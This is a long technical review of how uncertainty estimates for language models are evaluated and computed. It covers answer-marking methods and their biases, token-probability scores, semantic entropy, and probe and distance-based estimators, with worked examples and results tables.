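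LM-Polygraph's *Uncertainty Estimation Toolkit for Transformer Language Models* lists 37 methods, and its current stable release is version 0.5.0. It works with models on a researcher's own machine and with hosted models behind an OpenAI-compatible interface. The published comparison is older than this release and may not include every method in the toolkit. It used two open models, with 7 and 12 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini for scores that need only text.

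### Exact match and word overlap

Exact match counts an answer as right if it is identical to the reference, usually after some tidying of case and punctuation. This works well for an option letter or a final number, but it marks "the Danube river" wrong when the reference is "Danube".

ROUGE-L gives partial credit for the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in order, gaps allowed. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $m$ and the reference has $n$, then

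$$\text{precision} = \frac{\ell}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\ell}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\ell}{m+n}.$$

Most papers on uncertainty apply their cut-off to $F_1$. If the reference is "Danube", the nine-word answer "The river that flows through Vienna is the Danube" shares one word with it, so its $F_1$ is $2/10 = 0.2$. At the common cut-off of 0.3, it counts as wrong, as does any correct answer of six or more words when the reference is one word. Wrong answers can also count as correct. "The drug is not safe in pregnancy" reverses the meaning of the reference "The drug is safe in pregnancy", but its $F_1$ is 0.92.

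Recall alone does not penalize length, but it rewards hedging. "Either the Danube or the Rhine" has a recall of 1.

### AlignScore, code tests and language model judges

AlignScore replaces word matching with a language model that estimates how well one text supports another. Its training data include paraphrases, fact checking and natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For question answering, Vashurin and colleagues use it to check whether the model's answer supports the reference, so a correct answer with an added explanation can still get a high grade.

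For code, a computer runs the program on test cases and marks it right if it passes them all, however it is written. A wrong program can still be marked right if it fails only on inputs that the tests don't include.

A language model can also judge whether a proposed answer is correct, given the question and the reference answer. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 26 used this method and 19 used word overlap. Even papers that used the same type of marking differed in their prompts, judge models and cut-offs.

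### How often judges agree with people

Chauhan and colleagues had two people independently mark 400 short answers, half right and half wrong, from five datasets and two models, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The judge, also Gemini-2.5-Flash, agreed with one person on 98.8% of the answers and with the other on 96.2%, while the two people agreed with each other on 97.5%. The judge's agreement with them was as high for Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers as for GPT-4o's, so there was no sign that it favoured its own.

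This is strong evidence that the judge reliably marks short answers against a reference. The check did not include claims in long answers, so it provides little evidence about how well the judge marks those. The annotators, like the judge, compared each answer with the reference, so a mistake in the reference would have caused errors in both sets of marks.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a harder test, in which three people marked 200 answers from a Mistral model. The sample was chosen to include many answers on which ROUGE-L and a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. These figures appear to be Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, because they fit the precision and recall in the same table. The precision and recall imply that the judge matched the consensus on 173 of the 200 answers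 and ROUGE-L on 97. ROUGE-L marked 167 answers as wrong, and people considered 100 of those right.

Judges may also be less accurate in other languages. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's marks on claims with human marks and found 98% accuracy for English, but 89% each for Arabic, Russian and Chinese. The English sample had only 97 claims.

### When marking errors favour one score

Random marking errors do limited damage to a comparison. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out the effect on AUROC when the errors have nothing to do with the uncertainty score, once the true correctness of the answer is fixed. Let $u$ be the share of answers marked right that are truly right, and $v$ the share of answers marked wrong that are truly wrong. Their expression simplifies to

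$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)(u + v - 1).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are both 0.95, a true AUROC of 0.80 appears as 0.77 and one of 0.75 appears as 0.725. Both values move towards 0.5 but stay in the same order, as they do whenever $u + v$ exceeds 1.

The order can change when the errors are related to the score, often because both depend on answer length. Sequence probability multiplies numbers below 1, so it tends to fall as answers get longer. Two tokens with probability 0.9 each give 0.81, and ten give 0.35. ROUGE-L $F_1$ also penalizes long answers.

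Suppose a model answers four questions in 2, 3, 11 and 12 words, and only the first and last answers are right. A score that treats longer answers as less certain puts two of the four right-wrong pairs in the correct order, for an AUROC of 0.5. If ROUGE-L marks the 12-word answer wrong because of its length, the only answer still marked right is the shortest, and the AUROC rises to 1.

Santilli and colleagues tested whether the method used to mark answers right or wrong affects how uncertainty scores rank against each other. They used seven marking methods, eight uncertainty scores, four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA) and four models of about 7 billion parameters. When they kept the answers and scores fixed and changed only the marks, the ranking of the scores changed. Answer length, used alone as an uncertainty score, was competitive when the marks came from word overlap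 or similarity of text embeddings, but came last when they came from AlignScore or a language model prompted to judge the answers.

Four people also marked each of 450 answers from one model, 150 from each dataset except SQuAD. The prompted judge and AlignScore agreed with them most, followed by ROUGE-L recall with a cut-off of 1. These three methods also ranked the uncertainty scores more consistently than the others. For ROUGE-L $F_1$, agreement with people depended heavily on the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

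*The Illusion of Progress* shows how much the marking method can change AUROC. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, a score based on the average log-probability per token had an AUROC of 0.852 for the Mistral model under ROUGE-L but 0.584 under the judge. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, so it was the better of the two scores under the judge. The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is the first fall divided by the lower AUROC. As a share of the original AUROC, it is 31%. Some results rose under the judge, such as semantic entropy for a Llama model on TriviaQA, which went from 0.769 to 0.832.

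Length can also help predict whether an answer is correct. With the judge's marks, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across three datasets, close to semantic entropy's 0.732. This is hard to reconcile with Santilli and colleagues' tests, in which length ranked last. Their prompt asked for a single brief sentence, so the answers may have varied too little in length for it to be useful. A score that uses length is therefore not necessarily flawed, but researchers should not test it with marks that penalize length.

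Other biases shared by the uncertainty scores and the marking methods are harder to detect. On XSum, Vashurin and colleagues found that one score did far better than the rest under ROUGE-L, and they suspected that the marking was responsible. In translation, scores that use natural language inference to compare sampled answers did best under AlignScore, but not under COMET, a measure designed for translation. AlignScore is trained partly on natural language inference, so it may make some of the same mistakes as those scores, though nobody has shown that it does.

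Santilli and colleagues warn that an uncertainty score may also look too good when a language model judge marks the answers, if the same model helps to compute the score. This could happen in practice because toolkits such as *UQLM* (2025) include judge-based uncertainty scores among others. Showing the judge the reference answer when it marks should reduce the overlap between its marking and scoring errors, but may not remove it.

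### Marks as training data

A trained estimator is both trained and tested on marks of right and wrong. If ROUGE-L supplies both sets of marks, the estimator can learn to treat long answers as wrong even when they are correct, and doing so will improve its test result. A score computed from output probabilities benefits only if it also tends to rate long answers as more uncertain.

*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) describes an estimator that uses the marks in two stages of training. It first selects good answers by exact match or AlignScore and measures how far the hidden states of a new answer lie from theirs. A linear regression then learns to predict the quality grade from those distances. The tests again use accuracy and AlignScore for most datasets. When such an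 estimator beats sequence probability, part of its lead may therefore come from predicting the marking method's mistakes, although this design is normal and does not prove that the results are inflated.

Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on a judge's marks and another on ROUGE-L recall, then tested both under all seven marking methods. How well the probes did relative to probability-based scores varied greatly with the marks. A fair comparison therefore needs test marks from a source with different weaknesses, or at least a sample that people have checked.

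### How many test questions are enough

Even perfect marks leave chance variation from the choice of questions. For an AUROC of $A$ on $r$ right and $w$ wrong answers, a standard approximation for the standard error is

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (w-1)\left(\frac{A}{2-A} - A^2\right) + (r-1)\left(\frac{2A^2}{1+A} - A^2\right)}{rw}.$$

With an AUROC of 0.75 and 30% of answers wrong, this gives:

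| Test questions | Wrong answers | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 45 | 0.046 | ±0.09 |
| 500 | 150 | 0.025 | ±0.05 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 0.013 | ±0.025 |

Two scores tested on the same answers share some of this variation, so the difference between them is less noisy than if they were tested separately. If the errors in their AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8, the difference on 150 questions still has a standard error of about 0.03, so a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is well within noise. The number of wrong answers matters as much as the total. With only 7 wrong answers among 150, the standard error of a single score's AUROC rises to about 0.11.

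Published differences between methods are often smaller than the ± margins on their scores. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) reports 0.884 ± 0.045 for its own method and 0.878 ± 0.047 for an earlier one on the same measure, a difference too small to favor either method.

Repeated splits of one dataset do not remove this uncertainty. Chauhan and colleagues randomly split each dataset 25 times, training on 70% and testing on 30%, and compute confidence intervals across the splits. These intervals show how much the result depends on the split, but every split uses the same 1,000 questions, so the intervals can be too narrow for a claim about new questions. Similarly, the long answers to the 84 mushroom questions yield about 2,700 claims per model, but claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so they provide less information than 2,700 independent questions would.

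## Confidence scores computed from output probabilities

For a multiple-choice question $x$ whose options $y$ have probabilities $p(y \mid x)$, the maximum softmax probability is

$$\max_y \; p(y \mid x).$$

Eusebi and colleagues trace it to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

The confidence score for a multiple-choice answer depends on which tokens the softmax covers. Suppose a model gives "B" a probability of 0.54, the other three letters a combined 0.06, and words that could begin a sentence, such as "The", the remaining 0.40. The confidence is 0.54 over the whole vocabulary. Eusebi and colleagues compute it over the four letters alone, which gives 0.54/0.60 = 0.90. The probability given to other words varies between questions, so the two versions can rank answers differently.

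### Answers of several tokens

For a longer answer, let $p_i$ be the probability of its $i$-th token given the question and the tokens before it, and let $n$ be the number of tokens. The common scores combine these numbers in different ways.

| Score | Formula | Safer when |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | $p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$ | higher |
| Perplexity | $(p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$ | lower |
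| Mean token entropy | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i$, with $H_i = -\sum_v p_i(v)\ln p_i(v)$ | lower |
| Lowest token probability | $\min_i \, p_i$ | higher |

Many papers call the first score "maximum sequence probability" and shorten it to MSP, which other papers use for maximum softmax probability. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Some papers report the geometric mean itself, as length-normalised sequence probability, and it ranks answers in the same order. The lowest token probability is used as a score because one doubtful token may be enough to make an answer unreliable, as *Functional Entropy* (2026) explains in a study of model-written code.

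Entropy is the only one of the four scores that depends on how probability is spread over the tokens the model did not choose, because its formula sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the chosen token has a probability of 0.5 and one other token has the rest, the entropy is 0.69. If the rest is split evenly among fifty tokens, the entropy is 2.65. The other three scores are the same in both cases.

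For example, a short answer might have two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6, and a long one eight tokens, seven with probability 0.95 and one with 0.5. To simplify the entropy calculation, we assume that only one other token is possible at each step and that it has all the remaining probability.

| Score | Short answer | Long answer | Ranked as safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.48 | 0.35 | Short |
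| Perplexity | 1.44 | 1.14 | Long |
| Mean token entropy | 0.59 | 0.26 | Long |
| Lowest token probability | 0.60 | 0.50 | Short |

Dividing out the length reverses the order, and nothing in the arithmetic shows which order is better.

### Cost and access in 2026

None of these scores requires the model to generate extra text, but they need different probabilities. Sequence probability, perplexity and lowest token probability use only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Maximum softmax probability over the option letters needs a probability for each letter. Mean token entropy needs the whole distribution over tokens at every step, although *Functional Entropy* approximates the entropy from the few most likely tokens.

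Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all of this. With a hosted model, the provider decides whether to return the probabilities, usually as logarithms called logprobs, and the main providers have become more restrictive:

- **OpenAI.** According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave logprobs out of a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. In a forum thread about earlier models, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users who turned reasoning off could get the probability of each chosen token from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. Requests for two or more alternatives often failed, which would rule out entropy.
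- **Google.** Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service. A year later a developer asked on Google's forum why the newest models no longer returned them (J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). The reply, from someone whose role is unclear, was that this is intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* had lost them on 2.5 as well.
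- **Anthropic.** In September 2025, Anthropic listed the logprobs field as "ignored" in its guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software library.

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) faced the same limits in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They compared 80 models but have no token-probability results for Claude, DeepSeek's hosted models or OpenAI's o-series reasoning models. Outsiders therefore cannot test or use these scores on several of the strongest current systems.

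### Probability split among paraphrases

When a diagnosis has two common names, the model's probability is split between them, which can push a likely answer down the ranking. Suppose a model would write "heart attack" with probability 0.50, "myocardial infarction" with 0.45 and "angina" with 0.05 for one patient, and "asthma" with 0.60 and "bronchitis" with 0.40 for another. Sequence probability ranks "asthma" (0.60) as safer than "heart attack" (0.50), although the two names for the first patient's diagnosis have a combined probability of 0.95. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoCoA* that this sum can't be computed from a single generated answer, because the other wordings and their probabilities are unknown.

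Questions with several different correct answers cause a related problem, because the model's probability is split among those answers just as it is among paraphrases of a single answer. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B was right on 48.0% of questions with one correct answer and 61.7% of those with six, but its confidence, computed from perplexity, fell from 77.6 to 71.0. In a test set that mixes the two kinds of question, withholding low-confidence answers would tend to remove answers to the six-answer questions, which the model gets right more often.

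### Long answers that look doubtful

Sequence probability penalizes long answers. An answer of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each has a sequence probability of 0.13, while an answer of five tokens with a probability of 0.80 each has 0.33. The longer answer appears less certain even though the model assigned a higher probability to each of its tokens.

Perplexity removes the penalty on longer answers, but it can hide a low probability on one important token. Suppose a treatment plan has 40 tokens, of which 39 have a probability of 0.99 and the one that states the dose has 0.20. The geometric mean of these probabilities, which is the inverse of perplexity, is still 0.95. The lowest token probability does reveal the uncertain dose, but it could be just as low because of a harmless choice between "usually" and "often", and longer answers are more likely to contain such a choice.

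Length can also be real evidence. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* includes the number of tokens as a score in its own right, with these AUROCs for Llama-2-13B-Chat, a model from 2023:

| Score | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Sequence probability | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
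| Perplexity | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.25 |

On the first and last tasks, longer answers were much more likely to be wrong. Sequence probability benefited from that, and perplexity did worse than chance. (Sequence probability itself falls below chance on some other datasets, which a later section examines.)

*CoCoA* reports evidence for the opposite choice. On three newer open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, perplexity had a higher PRR than sequence probability in eight of nine combinations of model and task. For question answering with Llama 3.1 8B, the PRR was 0.53 for perplexity and 0.40 for sequence probability. The exception was summarization with the same model, where both scores had a PRR of 0.46 after rounding. An operator has to test both scores on the kind of answers the system will give.

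### Wrong answers with high probability

A better formula for the confidence score cannot help when the model gives a high probability to every part of a wrong answer. Eusebi and colleagues show one correct and one incorrect prediction by Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, both with a maximum softmax probability of about 0.97. For the larger Qwen2.5-72B, the risk-coverage curve spikes at low coverage on all five of their datasets, so some of the answers that a cautious operator would release first are wrong.

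When answers were sorted into bins by confidence, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of around 0.5 to 0.6 within the bins below the top one, close to chance. This is partly a product of the method, since answers in the same bin have nearly equal scores. Still, small differences in confidence give little indication of which answer to withhold.

Post-training, which is everything developers do after a base model has learned to predict text, makes the model's probabilities less trustworthy. It includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers, tuning on people's preferences, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) summarizes the usual finding that base models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and learning from human feedback damage this calibration even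 when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier studies with the same result.

A small calculation shows why rewards can do this. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and answer A is right for 60% of them and B for 40%. A model trained to imitate the correct answers learns to give A a probability of 0.6, which is calibrated. Under a reward of 1 for each right answer, a model that chooses A with probability $q$ earns on average

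$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The best-rewarded model is certain of A and still wrong 40% of the time. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) makes this argument in general terms.

Recent experiments suggest that post-training can make models more overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked Mistral and Llama models through successive stages of post-training and found that preference tuning and reinforcement learning increased the number of confident errors by up to 13.7 times. The probability distribution for the answer's first token also became sharper at each stage, which answer length cannot explain. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence, and a measure of its overconfidence on competition problems rose from 0.312 to 0.362, a modest increase from one model and one test.

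When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, a score based only on the probability of its final choice is less informative. By the time the model reaches "so the answer is", the next letter is nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) sampled many outputs per question and measured how often the final token had a probability above 0.99. It concludes that the samples vary too little in confidence for reinforcement learning to favour the calibrated ones.

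The results above concern calibration or counts of confident errors, but a change that worsens calibration can leave the ranking of answers intact. Tao and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models before and after post-training. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, so lower is better.

| Qwen3 model | ECE, base | ECE, post-trained | AUROC, base | AUROC, post-trained |
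|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.546 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 0.435 | 0.539 | 0.560 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.573 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 0.310 | 0.363 | 0.565 | 0.572 |
| 14B | 0.270 | 0.292 | 0.595 | 0.700 |
| 30B-A3B | 0.253 | 0.269 | 0.558 | 0.733 |

Tao and colleagues write that post-training improved both calibration and ranking for every kind of score they tested. But for token probabilities, their results show worse calibration in all six models and better ranking in five. The reward calculation suggests a possible reason. If A were right for 90% of the questions, the average reward would be $0.1 + 0.8q$, so the incentive to raise $q$ would be four times as strong as before. Training that stops before the model becomes certain could therefore inflate every confidence score and still give higher scores to the answers that are more likely to be correct.

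### How well the scores rank answers

Tao and colleagues ran the broadest test of a probability-based score so far. They asked each model to answer the 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro with a short explanation, a letter and a stated confidence. Their token score is 1 minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply. It therefore ranks answers as perplexity does and mostly measures the explanation, so the study does not test maximum softmax probability.

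| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, token probabilities | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.684 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.707 | 0.721 | 0.744 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.703 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.7% | 0.652 | 0.727 | 0.752 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.615 | 0.712 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.688 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
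| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 84.1% | 0.791 | 0.733 | 0.726 |

The hedging score comes from a second model, which checks the reply for words such as "probably". It had the best average across all the models. For the smallest models, its lead is partly an artefact, because they often failed to follow the instructions and the second model rated those replies, many of which were wrong, as uncertain.

Token probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers better when the Qwen3 models reasoned at length. AUROC rose by between 0.06 and 0.21 in all eight models that Tao and colleagues tested with and without long reasoning. They dropped about 17% of replies on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence score, and reasoning models sometimes ran out of space before answering. If the dropped replies were mostly to hard questions, the results describe an easier set than the full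 benchmark.

Better calibration also did not mean better ranking for GPT-4.1. Its token probabilities had an ECE of 0.074, compared with 0.176 for its stated confidence, but they ranked its answers less well.

Newer results come mainly from small models. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.75 for perplexity across eight datasets, in tests that include small Llama models. On one of the benchmarks in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, sequence probability reached 0.62 for Llama-3.2-1B and mean token entropy reached 0.58. An AUROC near 0.7 is useful for sorting a review queue, but it means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the score ranks the wrong one higher about three times in ten.

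### Semantic entropy and agreement between samples

The paraphrase problem has a direct remedy, which is to generate several answers and compare their meanings. Semantic entropy, which *CoCoA* credits to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures the spread over the groups. If $P(C)$ is the share of probability in group $C$,

$$\text{semantic entropy} = -\sum_C P(C)\ln P(C).$$

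Suppose ten samples contain "heart attack" five times, "myocardial infarction" four times and "angina" once. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same thing, gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. This version estimates $P(C)$ by counting samples, while other versions add up the sequence probabilities of the answers in each group.

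Agreement between samples scores the particular answer that the system will give. If $g_i$ is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between that answer and the $i$-th of $M$ samples, then

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(1-g_i).$$

With the same ten samples, "heart attack" has a disagreement of 0.1 and "angina" has 0.9, while semantic entropy is 0.33 whichever answer the system gives. The similarities usually come from a second model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes two common choices: a natural language inference model that checks each pair of answers in both directions, and the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the sentences.

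Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much compute as generating one, and comparing them takes more. But the count-based version of semantic entropy and the agreement score need only text, so they work with providers that hide token probabilities. OpenAI also requires developers to omit the temperature setting when reasoning is on, which may give operators less control over the sampling than they want.

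Sampling more answers does not always improve the ranking. Tao and colleagues compared an answer with ten further samples for seven post-trained Qwen3 models, and agreement had a higher AUROC than token probabilities in all seven. For the 32B model, agreement scored 0.817 and token probabilities 0.688. In *CoCoA*, by contrast, perplexity beat semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and task. The results might differ because *CoCoA* tested base models, whose probabilities had not been altered by post-training, or because its tasks included translation and summarization, where good answers can vary considerably.

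On more recent models, semantic entropy alone separates correct from incorrect answers moderately well. In *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026), its AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.75 over four datasets for GPT-4.1, and fell to 0.54 on one dataset for Llama 4 Maverick. Semantic entropy also counts different correct answers as disagreement. As the number of correct answers per question rose from one to six, confidence based on semantic entropy fell from 60.8 to 45.2 for the Llama model tested, a larger drop than for perplexity. If a model makes the same mistake in every sample, both semantic entropy and agreement give the wrong answer high confidence. Several later methods still multiply this kind of score by one based on a single answer's probability, because the two make sufficiently different errors.

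## Estimators trained on marked answers

To build any trained estimator, researchers mark a set of the language model's answers, extract features such as hidden states, and fit a small model to predict the marks from those features. The small model's prediction is then used as the score for new answers. Estimators differ mainly in the features they use.

The usual small model is logistic regression. If $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a list of weights of the same length and $b$ a constant, the predicted probability that the answer is right is

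$$p = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}.$$

Fitting means choosing the weights that minimize

$$-\sum_i \left[m_i \ln p_i + (1-m_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right] + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first sum penalizes confident wrong predictions. The second discourages large weights, which matters because a hidden state has thousands of numbers and the training set may have only a few hundred answers. With more weights than answers, some choice of weights will almost always reproduce every mark, even if someone assigned the marks by tossing a coin. A probe's success on its own training answers is therefore no evidence that it works.

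These estimators add little computation. Vazhentsev and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.04% for one probe, compared with 315% to 700% for scores that sample five more answers. But the operator needs access to the model's internal computation, which providers of hosted models do not normally give. The evidence comes mostly from open-weight models that researchers can run themselves.

### Probes on hidden states

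In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to a language model and trained it to predict whether the model could answer a question. They called this prediction P(IK), for "probability that I know". The model answered each training question 30 times, and the extra output learned from whether each answer was marked right or wrong. If 21 of the 30 answers to a question are right, the training loss is lowest when the prediction is 0.7. P(IK) therefore estimates the model's success rate on a question, regardless of which answer it gives. The researchers also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but early experiments showed no major gain.

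Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (2023) is a small neural network that classifies statements as true or false from a language model's hidden states. They originally trained it on statements with known truth values, which the language model read rather than generated. Vazhentsev, Fadeeva and colleagues argue in *Unconditional Truthfulness* (2025) that this limits its use on freely generated text. A model may well represent its own mistakes differently from false sentences it is given. Later comparisons train the same kind of network on the model's own graded answers.

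Anyone who builds a probe must choose which layer it reads. SAPLMA's users often take the middle layer. Phillips and colleagues instead choose the layer by cross-validation. They divide the training questions into five parts, train a probe for each layer on four parts, test it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has served as the test. They then train a final probe on all the training questions, using the layer with the best results. They don't use the test questions to choose the layer, since doing so would make the best of several dozen layers look better than it is.

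The position of the token matters too. For *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), researchers trained separate probes at four positions, using 7,227 TriviaQA questions:

- the last token of the prompt, before the answer begins
- the last token of the answer
- the first token after the answer
- the third token of the question, as a control

By the third token, the model has processed almost none of the question. A probe that did well at that point would have to rely on something other than information the model has stored about the answer, such as how certain types of question begin.

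A probe on the last prompt token can score a question before the model generates an answer. If a system uses the probe to withhold 40% of its answers, it never has to generate them, which saves considerable time when answers are long. But the probe scores only the question, so it cannot distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. This matters little at low temperature, when the model nearly always gives the same answer.

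### Predicting correctness or predicting semantic entropy

A semantic-entropy probe predicts whether the model's sampled answers to a question would differ in meaning, rather than whether an answer is correct. Its training data don't need to be marked right or wrong, because a program can compute semantic entropy from the samples alone. Once trained, the probe estimates semantic entropy from a single hidden state, so the operator doesn't have to sample ten answers to every new question.

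Phillips and colleagues trained both kinds of probe on the same hidden states. For each of three datasets and four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they used 1,000 questions, training on 700 and testing on 150. They trained the correctness probe on a language model judge's marks, and the entropy probe to predict whether a question's semantic entropy was above or below the median of the training questions. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models. The table's first score is the average log-probability per token, which ranks answers as perplexity does.

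| Dataset | Average log-probability | Semantic entropy | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.646 | 0.826 | 0.745 | 0.801 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 0.662 | 0.760 | 0.723 | 0.721 |
| MedicalQA | 0.622 | 0.702 | 0.610 | 0.659 |

The correctness probe beat average log-probability in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. It lost to semantic entropy, which takes far more computation, in eight and tied with it in one. The results depended heavily on the model. On TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.888 for Qwen3-4B, against 0.632 for average log-probability, but for Ministral 8B it was slightly behind, at 0.750 against 0.783. With 150 test questions, the gap for Ministral 8B could easily be chance, but the gap for Qwen3-4B is too large for that.

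The entropy probe ranked answers less well than semantic entropy in all 12 combinations, as expected of an approximation, though sometimes by only 0.001. It also shares semantic entropy's weakness with repeated mistakes, because it is trained to rate the questions that produce them as low risk. The correctness probe is trained on the marks instead, so it learns to rate those questions as high risk. Even among Qwen's TriviaQA answers with a semantic entropy of zero, the correctness probe's scores varied, and it often rated the wrong answers as riskier.

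An entropy probe is still a reasonable choice when marks are expensive or unreliable. On BioASQ, it did better than the correctness probe for three of the four models, even though it was trained without marks.

### Distance from good answers

A logistic probe looks for a direction in the space of hidden states that separates right answers from wrong ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues start from a different idea: the tokens of good answers occupy a certain region of that space, and an answer whose tokens lie far from it is suspect. They measure how far with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the numbers in a hidden state usually vary together. For a token with hidden state $h$ in a given layer, it is

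$$d = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean state of the tokens in good answers and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. (Strictly, this is the squared distance.)

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. Among tokens from good answers, the mean is $(2, 3)$, each number has a variance of 1, and the covariance is 0.8, so the two numbers usually rise and fall together. Then

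$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a token that deviates from the mean by $(a, b)$ has the distance

$$d = \frac{a^2 - 1.6\,ab + b^2}{0.36}.$$

A token at $(3, 4)$ deviates from the mean by $(1, 1)$, so its Mahalanobis distance is $0.4/0.36 = 1.1$. A token at $(3, 2)$ deviates by $(1, -1)$, so its distance is $3.6/0.36 = 10$. Both tokens are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the second has a much larger Mahalanobis distance because its first number is above average while its second is below, which rarely happens in good answers. An answer made of these two tokens has an average Mahalanobis distance of 5.6.

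The full method, called SATMD, has six steps:

1. Split the marked training answers into two halves.
2. In the first half, keep the tokens of good answers. For short answers, multiple choice and mathematics, "good" means an exact match with the reference, and for other tasks an AlignScore above 0.3.
3. Compute the mean and covariance of those tokens' hidden states in every layer.
4. For each answer in the second half, compute every token's distance in every layer and average over the tokens. This gives one number per layer.
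5. Reduce these numbers to ten principal components and fit a linear regression that predicts the answer's grade from them.
6. Recompute the means and covariances from all the training answers, and keep the regression as it is.

The split in step 1 is necessary because tokens used to estimate the mean and covariance lie closer to the mean than new tokens do. A regression fitted on the same answers would learn from distances that are too small. The principal components in step 5 are weighted sums of the layer distances, chosen to preserve as much of their variation as possible. Without them, the regression could overfit by giving large opposite weights to neighbouring layers, whose distances are strongly correlated.

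Some tokens are far from the mean only because they are rare, such as the name of an unusual drug. To correct for this, a variant called SATRMD computes a second mean and covariance from tokens that the model generates for unrelated prompts. It then subtracts a token's distance to this background from its distance to good answers. If a rare drug name has a distance of 10 from good answers and 9 from the background, its relative distance is 1. A token with distances of 6 and 1 has a relative distance of 5, so it counts as more suspicious than the drug name even though it is closer to good answers.

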